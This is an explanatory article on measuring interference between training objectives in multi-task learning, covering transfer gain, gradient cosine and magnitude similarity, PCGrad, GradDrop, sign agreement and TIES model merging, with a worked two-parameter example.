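# Measuring interference between training objectives with gradient similarity, task affinity and transfer matrices

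## Joint training and what counts as interference

Multi-task learning trains one machine-learning model on several objectives at once, rather than a separate model for each. An objective, or task, is anything a training procedure can score, such as naming the object in a photograph, translating English into Spanish, or solving mathematics problems. Joint training often helps, because what a network learns for one task can be useful for another. It can also do harm, which researchers call interference or negative transfer. Training the model both jointly and separately and comparing the results is the reliable way to detect interference, but it takes a lot of compute, so researchers have proposed measures that need less. Most of these use the direction in which each objective would change the model at some point in training. Whether they can replace the full comparison depends on what "interference"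 means, and the literature uses the word for at least three different things.

### Losses, gradients and shared parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on an objective. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Since the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, a gradient step moves the parameters the opposite way. It multiplies each entry by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the matching parameter. The gradient describes the slope only at the current parameter values, so training computes a new one after each step, often many thousands of times.

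In the standard arrangement for training on several tasks, which *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) already used, the inputs feed a shared hidden layer with one output per task on top. In one experiment, the main task was to steer a simulated vehicle from a strip of road image 32 pixels wide, and Caruana added eight further outputs, including the position of the road's left edge and the number of lanes. The steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best single-task network trained on the same images. This advantage disappeared when Caruana randomly shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which kept the extra outputs but made their labels meaningless. The gain therefore came from the information in the extra labels, not from having more outputs.

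Modern descriptions keep this structure and write it as a sum. Let θ stand for the shared parameters, which every task uses, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the task-specific parameters, usually the output layers belonging to one task each. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the usual training problem as the minimisation of a weighted sum, which for two tasks is

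w₁L₁(θ, φ₁) + w₂L₂(θ, φ₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two losses and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. The two groups of parameters then receive different updates, as *Leveraging convergence behavior to balance conflicting tasks in multi-task learning* (2022) sets out. A task's own output layer follows that task's gradient alone, while the shared parameters follow the weighted sum of all the gradients. It is in the shared parameters that a step for one task can undo progress on another.

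Sener and Koltun object that the weighted sum makes sense only if one setting of the parameters works well for every task, which they think is rare. If one trained network is better at task A and another is better at task B, we cannot rank them without first deciding how much each task matters. We can still discard any network if another is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The remaining networks are Pareto optimal, and choosing among them means trading performance on one task for performance on another.

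*Multi-task problems are not multi-objective* (2021) disputes that picture for the ordinary multi-task case. Each task's loss depends on its own output, so one could always train a separate network for each task, and people choose to share parameters for efficiency. The paper contrasts this with a model that has to be both accurate and free of discrimination by race or gender. Both of those objectives apply to the same output, and no part of the model is specific to either one. More parameters may give separate tasks enough capacity to stop interfering with each other, but a larger network will not reconcile two objectives that require different outputs for the same input.

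### Transfer gain and negative transfer

To say that joint training helped or hurt a task, one needs a comparison. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, consider a target task, whose performance is of interest, and an auxiliary task, which is there to help. The target's loss has weight 1 and the auxiliary's loss has weight λ. The transfer gain is

TG(λ) = P(joint training with weight λ) − P(training on the target alone)

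where P is a performance score such as accuracy, with higher values better. The model in the second term is the single-task baseline. Negative transfer is a transfer gain below zero.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish weak and strong negative transfer. It is weak if the gain is negative at the auxiliary task's current weight, λ, and strong if the gain is negative at every weight above zero. Read literally, the weak definition includes the strong cases, but in practice the distinction that matters is whether a different weight would have avoided the harm. In their image-recognition tests, recognising paintings was an example of weak negative transfer and recognising quick sketches was an example of strong negative transfer. Strong negative transfer need not be large, because shrinking λ towards zero turns joint training back into training on the target alone.

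Whether joint training appears to cause interference can depend on the baseline. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) insist on running the same training algorithm with and without the other task's data. If a jointly trained model does worse than the best model any method could produce from the target data, the shortfall may be due entirely to the difference in methods. Caruana compared each joint network with the best of several single-task networks of different sizes, a test he acknowledged favoured the single-task side. That bias makes a gain from joint training more convincing but a loss harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues also note that the result depends on the amount of labelled target data. With very little, the baseline is so poor that almost any extra data helps, but with plenty, even a slightly different source can do harm.

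*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) traces negative transfer to the capacity of the shared part of the model, the relationship between the tasks' input data, and the loss weights. Increasing capacity can turn negative transfer into positive transfer. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) describe a language pair with 15 million training examples, a fifth of all the data in the mixture. Joint training severely harmed performance on this pair in networks of 11 million and 44 million parameters, did no harm at 176 million, and significantly improved performance at about 705 million. A claim that two tasks interfere is therefore incomplete without the model, the data and the loss weights.

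A single transfer gain is also an average, so a positive gain can hide losses on particular problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a language model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone with one trained on several domains together. It tests them on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems. The jointly trained model had a higher success rate overall, but it did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and the same on 3. Some of those 27 differences may be due to chance, since success rates on individual problems can still vary by luck over 64 attempts.

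### Three things called interference

In one use of the term, objective A interferes with objective B when a single gradient step that lowers A's loss raises B's. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines interference this way for pairs of training examples, "at an instant in time". The paper is about continual learning, in which tasks arrive one after another and a network tends to forget the earlier ones. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) likewise defines interference as the rise in an old task's loss after one small step, and estimates that rise with a linear approximation of the loss. Interference in this sense doesn't determine where training will end, because B's loss may rise on one step and fall over the next hundred.

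Another type of claim is that B's loss on the training examples is higher at the end of the run than it would have been if B had trained alone. Sener and Koltun's trade-offs are of this type, because they define their losses over the training data. This comparison reflects the whole course of training, but it doesn't show how well the network will do on examples it has not seen.

In the remaining use, interference means that the jointly trained model performs worse than the single-task baseline on held-out examples of B. Most people who train models would understand negative transfer this way. Shaham and colleagues define interference as the relative difference in test loss between a model trained on one translation direction and a model trained on many. *Interference Matrix* (Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to pairs drawn from 83 languages.

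These are different quantities, and one can change without the others. A network can overfit its training examples, so an objective that prevents this may raise B's training loss while improving B's performance on new data. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, found that joint runs generally finished with a higher training loss than single-task runs, even though some tasks improved on test data. Riemer and colleagues define interference as mutual, so if learning one example sets back another, the reverse also holds. Alastruey and colleagues found that interference measured by held-out loss could be lopsided. Welsh, for instance, did little harm to the languages it shared a model with but was harmed a good deal by them.

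The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse conflict between gradients with harm to final performance. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) gives "negative interference" as another name for negative transfer, and in the same sentence lists conflicting gradients as a possible cause of it. *RotoGrad* (2021) describes negative transfer as harm to overall performance from uneven competition for the shared parameters, then proposes to study it through the updates to those parameters. This may be a reasonable research strategy, but it relies on the empirical claim that problems in the updates show up as worse performance in the trained model.

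Most proposed measures of interference describe the effect of a single update at one point in training. They include the angle between two gradients, the share of parameters on which the gradients agree in sign, and the change in one task's loss after a trial update for another. The people who use these measures mostly want to know how well the model will perform on new data at the end of training. A transfer matrix, which is a table of final results from training tasks together, records that performance directly, but it requires the training runs that the other measures are meant to avoid.

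### A two-parameter example

An example small enough to work by hand gives a case in which the outcome is known exactly. Let the whole model consist of two parameters, x and y, both shared, and let the two objectives be

L_A = ½(x − 1)² + ½y²

L_B = ½(x + 1)² + ½y²

Both losses fall as y approaches 0, but L_A is lowest at x = 1 and L_B at x = −1. Trained alone, A reaches a loss of 0 at (1, 0) and B at (−1, 0).

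Joint training with equal weights minimizes the sum of the losses, x² + y² + 1, which is smallest at (0, 0), where each loss is ½. Suppose training starts at (0, 4), where each loss is 8½. The sum has no slope in the x direction along the line x = 0, so with a suitably small learning rate joint training moves straight down the y axis to (0, 0). Both loss curves fall from 8½ to ½ with no sign of trouble, but each objective finishes with a loss ½ higher than it would have reached alone.

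Changing the weights shifts loss from one objective to the other. With weight 1 on A and weight λ on B, training settles at x = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), y = 0, where A's loss is 2λ²/(1 + λ)². At λ = ⅓, A finishes with a loss of ⅛ and B with a loss of 1⅛. No positive λ brings A's loss to 0, so if performance is measured by loss, A shows strong negative transfer in Jiang and colleagues' sense, and by symmetry so does B. Only changing the model would remove the conflict. If each objective had its own copy of x and y were still shared, both losses would reach 0.

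The example contains no data, so there is no difference between training examples and unseen ones. It can show how the effect of a single update relates to the losses at the end of training, but not how either relates to performance on unseen examples.

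## The angle between two objectives' gradients

A gradient step for objective A also changes the parameters that objective B depends on. If the step is small, the two gradients are enough to estimate whether B's loss will rise or fall, and by how much. The best-known measure of interference, the gradient cosine, comes from this estimate and is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients on the shared parameters.

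### What a step for one objective does to another

Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of L_A and L_B on the shared parameters θ, and η for the learning rate. A step for A changes each parameter by −η times the matching entry of g_A. The matching entry of g_B is the rate at which L_B rises with that parameter, so the change in L_B due to that parameter is about −η times the product of the two entries. Adding these up over all the parameters gives

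L_B(θ − ηg_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η g_A·g_B

where the dot product g_A·g_B is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. If the dot product is positive, A's step lowers B's loss, and if it is negative, A's step raises it.

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the slope of L_B as constant during the step. For smooth losses, *Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) bounds the error by a term that grows with the square of the learning rate η. Halving η therefore halves the estimated effect but cuts the bound to a quarter. In the two-parameter example, the gradients at the starting point (0, 4) are g_A = (−1, 4) and g_B = (1, 4), and their dot product is −1 + 16 = 15. With η = 0.1, the estimated drop in B's loss from a step for A is 1.5. The step leads to (0.1, 3.6), where B's loss has actually fallen by 1.415.

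In joint training with equal weights, B's own gradient moves the parameters too, and B's loss changes by about −η(‖g_B‖² + g_A·g_B). Here ‖g_B‖ is the norm, or length, of g_B, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the dot product is negative, A's gradient cancels part of B's progress, but B's loss still falls as long as the size of the dot product is less than ‖g_B‖². Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, therefore compare each task's gradient with the average gradient. If the dot product of those two is negative, a small joint step increases that task's loss.

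The estimate assumes that training subtracts the raw gradient. Large networks usually train with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter using a record of past gradients. For these optimizers, *Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation* recommends using the recorded movement of the parameters instead, because the raw gradient does not describe the step.

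Researchers also use this dot product to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) describes Grad-Dot, which takes the dot product between a training example's loss gradient and the gradient of a test measurement, and Grad-Cos, which uses the cosine instead.

### The gradient cosine and the relative size of gradients

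The dot product depends on both the directions of the gradients and their lengths. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions:

cos(g_A, g_B) = g_A·g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is below zero. *Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2025) uses the term more loosely, describing gradient conflict as a difference in direction and magnitude.

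Dividing by the gradients' lengths keeps the sign of the estimated effect but discards its size. At a cosine of −0.5, a step for A could cancel most of B's progress or make no noticeable difference to it, depending on the lengths of the two gradients. The cosine also doesn't depend on the loss weights. Multiplying L_A by 100 makes its gradient 100 times longer and leaves the cosine unchanged, although the joint update now follows A almost entirely. Because the cosine is symmetric, it also can't represent asymmetric harm like the harm Alastruey and colleagues found for Welsh.

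To recover some of the lost information, Yu and colleagues define the gradient magnitude similarity:

Φ(g_A, g_B) = 2‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²)

Gradient magnitude similarity equals 1 when the gradients have the same length, 0.8 when one is twice as long as the other, and about 0.2 when one is ten times as long. It doesn't indicate which gradient is longer.

The two numbers belong together because the same cosine can be harmless or harmful depending on the lengths. From the estimate for a joint step with equal weights, B's loss rises only if

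cos(g_A, g_B) < −‖g_B‖ / ‖g_A‖

If the gradients are equally long, the right-hand side is −1, so a small joint step can't raise either loss, whatever the angle between them. If g_A is five times as long as g_B, a small joint step raises B's loss whenever the cosine is below −0.2. At that length ratio, Φ is about 0.38.

However, a low magnitude similarity can have a trivial cause. Borsani, Rosani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient Similarity Surgery in Multi-Task Deep Learning* that gradients may differ in length because the losses are on different scales, or because one loss is steeper at that point.

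### The cosine along a training run

In the two-parameter example, joint training moves straight down from (0, 4) to (0, 0). At a point (0, y) on this path, the gradients are (−1, y) and (1, y), so their dot product is y² − 1 and their cosine is (y² − 1)/(y² + 1).

| Position | Dot product | Gradient cosine | Loss of each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 15 | 15/17 ≈ 0.88 | 8.5 |
| (0, 2) | 3 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
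| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, ½) | −0.75 | −0.60 | 0.625 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The disagreement over x contributes −1 to the dot product in every row. At the start, the agreement over y contributes 16, so the cosine is high despite the conflict. Training then removes the part of the problem on which the objectives agree, so their disagreement makes up a growing share of what remains. Someone who measured the cosine only near the start would conclude that A and B train well together, although each finishes with a loss ½ higher than it would reach alone.

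Joint training can improve both objectives even when the cosine is negative. Between (0, 1) and (0, 0) the cosine is negative, so a small step for A alone would raise B's loss. Each joint step still lowers both losses, because the two gradients have the same length everywhere on this path.

### Using an auxiliary loss only while it agrees

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, also use the cosine during training, to decide when an auxiliary task should influence the main task. At each step, their method computes the cosine between the two tasks' gradients on the shared parameters. It updates those parameters with the sum of the gradients if the cosine is zero or above, and with the main task's gradient alone if it is negative. A weighted version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine when the cosine is positive.

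Du and colleagues illustrate the rule with a single parameter θ, a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ². At θ = −20, increasing θ lowers both losses, so the cosine is 1 and the auxiliary loss helps. At θ = 5, increasing θ lowers the main loss but raises the auxiliary loss, so the cosine is −1 and the rule switches the auxiliary loss off.

They prove that training under this rule converges on the main task if the steps are small enough. The proof takes the dot product of the combined update with the main gradient. The main gradient contributes its squared length, and the auxiliary gradient contributes zero or more, because the rule excludes it whenever its contribution would be negative. The total is therefore positive wherever the main gradient is nonzero, and a sufficiently small step from any such point lowers the main loss.

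The guarantee doesn't cover speed. Du and colleagues construct a case in which the auxiliary loss tends to push training into a flat region, where the main loss still falls but only slowly. The guarantee also doesn't show that the rule excludes the right steps, since a step that raises the main loss now may lead to a better solution later. When the cosine is 1, the auxiliary gradient points in exactly the same direction as the main one and has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so any further benefit has to come from gradients that are not perfectly aligned.

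In one experiment by Du and colleagues, a network learned to recognise two classes of photograph, one as the main task and the other as the auxiliary. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, for which it was mostly negative. With dissimilar pairs, ordinary joint training did worse than the single-task baseline throughout. The cosine rule eventually matched the baseline's accuracy, but it did not block the harm until about step 15,000, a delay Du and colleagues attribute partly to noise in the estimated cosine.

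Such errors can lower performance, as another experiment shows. An agent learned to collect rewards in small grid worlds and could also imitate a teacher that had trained before the most valuable rewards disappeared. After 10,000 steps, the agent scored slightly above 1 point without the teacher, about 1 point when it always imitated the teacher, and about 3 points when the cosine determined whether it imitated the teacher. But when the teacher's advice was perfect, the cosine rule did worse than constant imitation, because noisy gradients made it hard to tell that the two objectives agreed.

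### Projecting conflicts away

For cases where every task matters and none can be switched off, Yu and colleagues proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which changes the tasks' gradients before adding them together. Researchers in continual learning had been projecting gradients since 2017 to protect tasks a network had already learned. PCGrad applies the idea to tasks trained at the same time.

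Yu and colleagues propose that a negative cosine does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the joint loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly along the step. A negative cosine alone is not harmful in their view, because the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the summed loss. When all three conditions hold, the longer gradient dominates the update, and high curvature makes the first-order estimate overstate the dominant task's gain and understate the harm to the other task. In a two-parameter problem they built, with a steep, narrow valley for each task, the Adam optimizer stalled where all three conditions held.

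PCGrad acts on the conflict between the gradients. If the cosine is negative, it replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

which is g_A without its component along g_B. It does the same to g_B, using the original g_A, and adds the results. If the cosine is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients alone. With more than two tasks, it goes through the others in random order.

Take g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−3, 4), which have lengths 1 and 5. Their dot product is −3 and their cosine is −0.6. PCGrad makes these changes:

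- g_A becomes (1, 0) + (3/25)(−3, 4) = (0.64, 0.48)
- g_B becomes (−3, 4) + 3(1, 0) = (0, 4)

The ordinary sum of the gradients is (−2, 4). Its dot product with g_A is −2, so an ordinary joint step raises A's loss by about 2η. The PCGrad sum is (0.64, 4.48), whose dot product with g_A is 0.64, so A's loss falls. B's loss still falls, but by about 16η instead of 22η.

For two tasks, this projection is equivalent to reweighting the two gradients. The PCGrad sum in the example equals 4g_A + 1.12g_B, so the shorter gradient, g_A, gains far more weight than g_B. When the gradients are equally long, both weights rise by the same factor, and PCGrad only lengthens the ordinary step. At (0, ½) in the earlier example, it moves in the same direction as ordinary joint training, but 1.6 times as far.

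Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad with two tasks converges either to the lowest joint loss or to a point where the cosine is exactly −1. The proof assumes that both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and that the learning rate is at most 1/M, where M is the fastest rate at which the gradient of the joint loss can change. Where the cosine is −1, the projections remove both gradients entirely, so training stops even if the joint loss could still fall. In the earlier example, this happens at (0.6, 0), where the losses of 0.08 and 1.28 sum to 1.36, compared with a sum of 1 at (0, 0). Yu and colleagues argue that randomness in real gradients makes a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely.

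Liu and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because where PCGrad stops may depend heavily on where it started. Their method, CAGrad, searches the updates close to the average gradient for the one that gives the worst-off task the best result. They prove that if the search stays close enough to the average gradient, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero.

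The other result gives conditions under which a single PCGrad step leaves the joint loss no higher than an ordinary step from the same point does. The cosine must be at or below −Φ, a condition that combines opposed directions with unequal lengths, the curvature must be high, and the learning rate must be large. The required learning rate is at least 2/M, twice the maximum in the convergence proof, so the two guarantees never apply to the same step. It also follows from the proof that an ordinary step of that length overshoots and fails to lower the joint loss. The result therefore fits the account of training stuck in a steep valley, but it gives little reason to expect an advantage when the learning rate suits the problem. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also do better in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

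To check whether the three conditions occur in practice, Yu and colleagues tracked the first 100 iterations of training on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. The curvature stayed positive and increased. Most iterations with a negative cosine also met the condition on the cosine and the lengths until the PCGrad run began to learn the button task. The share then fell. These results make the explanation plausible for this pair of tasks, but they don't show how often the three conditions occur together elsewhere. Yu and colleagues also reported better final performance with PCGrad on several benchmarks, though later work disputes whether removing conflict was the reason.

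PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every task, whereas ordinary joint training needs only the gradient of the summed loss. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the extra computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) divides the parameters into separate modules and applies PCGrad's projection within each one, instead of treating the whole gradient as a single vector. This can reveal conflicts that don't show up in the cosine over all the parameters. If x and y were separate modules in the two-parameter example, the x module would have a cosine of −1 at (0, 4), where the overall cosine is 0.88.

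### Acting on length instead of angle

Borsani and colleagues use the magnitude similarity and ignore the angle. They argue that opposed gradients of similar length only slow training down, whereas one very long gradient can stop the other tasks from converging. Their method, SAM-GS, averages the magnitude similarity over all pairs of tasks at each step. If this average is below a threshold, it rescales the gradients to a common length before adding them. Otherwise it speeds training up with a running average of each task's past gradients, which it relies on less if the gradients' lengths have recently differed a lot.

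The benchmark experiments used a threshold of 0.9. The average, as written, includes each gradient's similarity with itself, so with two tasks, rescaling begins when one gradient is more than twice as long as the other.

Borsani and colleagues compared SAM-GS with other methods by the average percentage change in performance from single-task baselines. On three indoor-scene tasks, SAM-GS was 5.3% better than the baselines, and the next-best method was 4.9% better. On 40 facial attributes, every method did worse than the baselines, but SAM-GS came closest, at 3.3% worse against 4.6% for the runner-up. On two street-scene tasks, SAM-GS was 6.4% worse than the baselines, while the best method was 5.3% worse. Borsani and colleagues describe that method as addressing only the angle, and they suggest that opposed gradient directions matter more in that dataset. Their results therefore support ignoring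 the angle more strongly on some datasets than on others.

The inequality for joint steps supports part of their argument, because a small joint step can't raise either loss when the two gradients are equally long. With three tasks, such a step can raise a loss, because two gradients pointing one way can outweigh a third of the same length pointing the other way. Even with two tasks, equal gradient lengths don't guarantee a good final result. In the two-parameter example, the magnitude similarity is 1 from (0, 4) to (0, 0), yet both losses end higher than they would if each objective were trained alone. Borsani and colleagues acknowledge that SAM-GS doesn't yet deal with points where training stalls because the tasks' gradients are similar in length and opposite in direction.

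## Counting the parameters on which gradients agree in sign

The sign of a gradient's entry for a parameter decides whether a step raises or lowers that parameter. A simple way to measure conflict between two objectives is to compute their sign agreement, the fraction of shared parameters that both would move in the same direction. This fraction excludes parameters where either gradient is zero.

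### The chance level and the link to the cosine

If two gradients had unrelated signs, with positive and negative equally common, their signs would match on about half of the parameters by chance. With a million parameters and independent signs, the share of matches would rarely differ from ½ by more than 0.001, though the entries of real gradients are not independent.

For two lists of numbers that follow bell curves and have cosine c, the expected sign agreement is

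½ + arcsin(c)/π

a formula that Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, apply to changes in a model's weights. A cosine of 0.1 gives about 53% and a cosine of 0.5 gives about 67%. If gradients always behaved this way, counting signs would add nothing to the cosine. The two measures come apart when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

Suppose a network has ten shared parameters. A's gradient is 4 on the first and 1 on each of the others, while B's is −4 on the first and matches A's on the rest. Nine of the ten signs match, so sign agreement is 90%. But the one opposed entry is large enough to make the dot product negative, at −16 + 9 = −7. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is −7/25 = −0.28.

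In the two-parameter example, sign agreement stays at ½ from (0, 4) until just before (0, 0), because the gradients' signs differ for x and match for y. The count therefore reflects the disagreement over x from the start, while the cosine is still high, but it doesn't show that this disagreement comes to dominate. At (0, 0) both gradients are zero for y, so the count includes only x and sign agreement drops to 0.

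### Why signs suit Adam

Ignoring gradient size matters less when training uses Adam than when it subtracts the raw gradient, because Adam largely removes size too. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) notes that without the averaging, and without a small constant that prevents division by zero, only the sign is left. Every parameter then moves by the same amount, η.

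Under that rule, a step for A changes B's loss by about −η times the sum of B's gradient entries, each multiplied by the sign of A's corresponding entry. In the ten-parameter case the sum is −4 + 9 = 5, so B's loss falls by about 5η, whereas an ordinary gradient step for A would raise it by about 7η. Whether the two objectives conflict at this point depends on the optimizer, and the 90% agreement is the better guide for sign steps. It is still imperfect because the effect depends on the size of B's entries, though not A's. If B's first entry were −10, sign agreement would still be 90%, but A's sign step would raise B's loss.

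Orvieto and Gower measured how closely sign steps imitate Adam by training language models with 160 million parameters. They compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out text:

| Training rule | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with a running average | 53.6 |
| Sign of each new gradient | 36.8 |
| Sign of a running average of gradients | 23.2 |
| Adam | 21.9 |

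Taking the sign of the gradient's running average closed 96% of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, although Adam reached the same result with three quarters as much training. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) reports that sign steps perform comparably to Adam with a suitable learning-rate schedule. Signs from a single batch are much cruder, which suggests averaging each objective's gradient over many steps before counting agreements in sign.

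*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that multiplying a task's loss by a constant leaves Adam's updates to that task's own output layer unchanged. Loss weights still affect the shared parameters, because Adam's updates there depend on the sum of the tasks' weighted gradients. If an optimizer uses only the sign of that sum, sign agreement is the share of parameters whose update direction no choice of positive weights can change. For the other parameters, the larger weighted gradient determines the direction.

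### GradDrop and sign purity

Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, built a training method on the idea that tasks conflict wherever their gradients differ in sign. The method, GradDrop, starts from a quantity called sign purity. For one parameter, it is

P = ½(1 + sum of the tasks' gradients / sum of their absolute values)

P is 1 if every task's gradient is positive, 0 if every one is negative, and ½ if the gradients sum to zero. The tasks fully agree in sign when P is 0 or 1. At (0, 4) in the two-parameter example, the gradients for x are −1 and 1, so P = ½(1 + 0/2) = ½. For y they are 4 and 4, so P = ½(1 + 8/8) = 1.

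At each training step, GradDrop does the following for every position:

1. It computes P and draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If P is larger than the random number, it keeps the positive gradients and sets the negative ones to zero. Otherwise it keeps the negative ones.
3. It adds up the gradients it has kept.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with gradients of 7 and −3, for which P is 0.7. GradDrop uses 7 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3, which averages 4.9 − 0.9 = 4, the same as the ordinary sum. The method therefore adds noise where tasks disagree but doesn't change the average update. To save computation, they usually apply it to the outputs of the last shared layer instead of to every weight.

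Sign purity, P, is the positive gradients' share of the total absolute gradient, so it depends on the gradients' sizes as well as their signs. If one task has a gradient of 7 and three others have −1 each, P is 0.7 even though most of the gradients are negative. P describes one parameter across all tasks, whereas sign agreement counts parameters for a pair of tasks.

Chen and colleagues prove that GradDrop's update is certain to be zero only where every task's own gradient is zero, which they call a joint minimum. Ordinary joint training can also stop where nonzero task gradients cancel, as at (0, 0) in the example. There GradDrop would still move x by η, left or right with equal probability. This example has no joint minimum, so GradDrop would keep moving around x = 0 without finding a better solution.

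On a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to recognise, GradDrop lowered the error rate from 8.71% to 8.52%. A version that ignored P and chose the sign by coin toss achieved more than half of that improvement, with an error rate of 8.60%. Knowing which sign predominates seems to have mattered more for detecting vehicles in laser scans. On a score that also penalises getting a vehicle's heading wrong, ordinary training reached 53, the coin-toss version 50.5 and GradDrop 56.0.

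### A version that ignores sign

In a wider critique of multi-task optimizers, Kurin and colleagues show that GradDrop's main stated property doesn't require signs. Their variant randomly includes or drops each task's whole loss with a fixed probability. As long as that probability is below 1, a task with a nonzero gradient will sometimes be the only one included, so the update is always zero only if every task's gradient is zero. At (0, 0) in the example, this variant would sometimes train on A alone and move x to the right, without comparing A's gradient with B's.

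They also found that randomly masking gradients without regard to sign closely matched GradDrop's results on the celebrity photographs. They attribute this to both methods adding noise, which reduces overfitting. The result weakens the argument that GradDrop's success shows sign conflict is harmful, because random masking ignores sign yet has the same guarantee and, on this dataset, performs about as well. It doesn't show that sign agreement is uninformative. The vehicle results are consistent with a benefit from sign information, and neither comparison tests whether sign agreement predicts a task's transfer gain.

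### Comparing finished models

A related statistic compares models after training. Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. Each copy has a task vector, its final weights minus the pretrained ones. Two task vectors conflict in sign on a parameter when the two training runs moved it in opposite directions overall. Task vectors add up many steps along paths that separate after the start, unlike gradient signs, which describe only the next step from a shared point.

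*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) treats sign conflicts between task vectors as a main cause of poor merges. Its method first trims each task vector to its largest entries, typically the top 20%. For each parameter, it then chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the entries with that sign. It scales the result and adds it to the pretrained weights.

In the two-parameter example, training from (0, 4) on each objective alone gives task vectors (1, −4) and (−1, −4). With no trimming and a scale of 1, TIES averages the y entries to −4 and leaves x at 0 because the x entries tie. The merged model is (0, 0), where joint training also ends. Each loss is again ½, because electing a sign can't remove a conflict built into the objectives.

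Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between models fine-tuned on the same task, so a conflict needn't reflect different objectives. When they randomly flipped signs among the largest 20% or 30% of entries, performance fell steadily, but flipping signs among the remaining 80% or 70% had little effect. A count over all parameters therefore mostly includes signs that hardly affect performance.

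The best evidence in TIES-Merging that signs matter comes from merging models for eleven language tasks. TIES averaged 66.4 with its own elected signs and 72.0 with signs taken from a jointly trained model, which itself scored 73.1. Better signs helped, but finding them took the joint training run that merging is supposed to avoid. The result also compares ways of choosing signs, so it doesn't show whether the amount of sign disagreement between separate models predicts how badly they merge.

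### Whether sign conflict predicts bad merges

Tests from 2026 mostly suggest that it doesn't. One difficulty is choosing the right chance level. Khan and colleagues compared specialised versions of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, measuring each version's changes from the same ordinary fine-tuned model. Signs agreed on 66.5% of the parameters that both versions changed, and on 88.4% of those where both changes were among the largest 20%. Sign agreement well above ½ was no evidence that the specialisms were compatible, because subtracting the same model from both versions puts the same training noise into both differences. The formula above, applied to the cosines of these differences, gives 65.0%. Even two ordinary fine-tuned models had a cosine of 0.50 against that reference.

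Khan and colleagues also separated the effect of signs from that of size. Adding four specialists' full changes kept 42% of their gains and lowered general accuracy by 9 points. TIES at its best setting kept 76% and raised general accuracy by 1.1 points. Adding the changes at half strength, regardless of sign, kept 75% and raised general accuracy by the same amount. They chose both settings using the test questions, which inflates both methods' results, but the comparison suggests that the full sum failed largely because it was too big.

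Sign agreement near chance does not necessarily predict poor results. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), specialists trained by reinforcement learning agreed on 51.9% of signs. The merged and jointly trained models still performed similarly, with no significant difference on 168 test tasks, although a test of that size could miss a modest difference.

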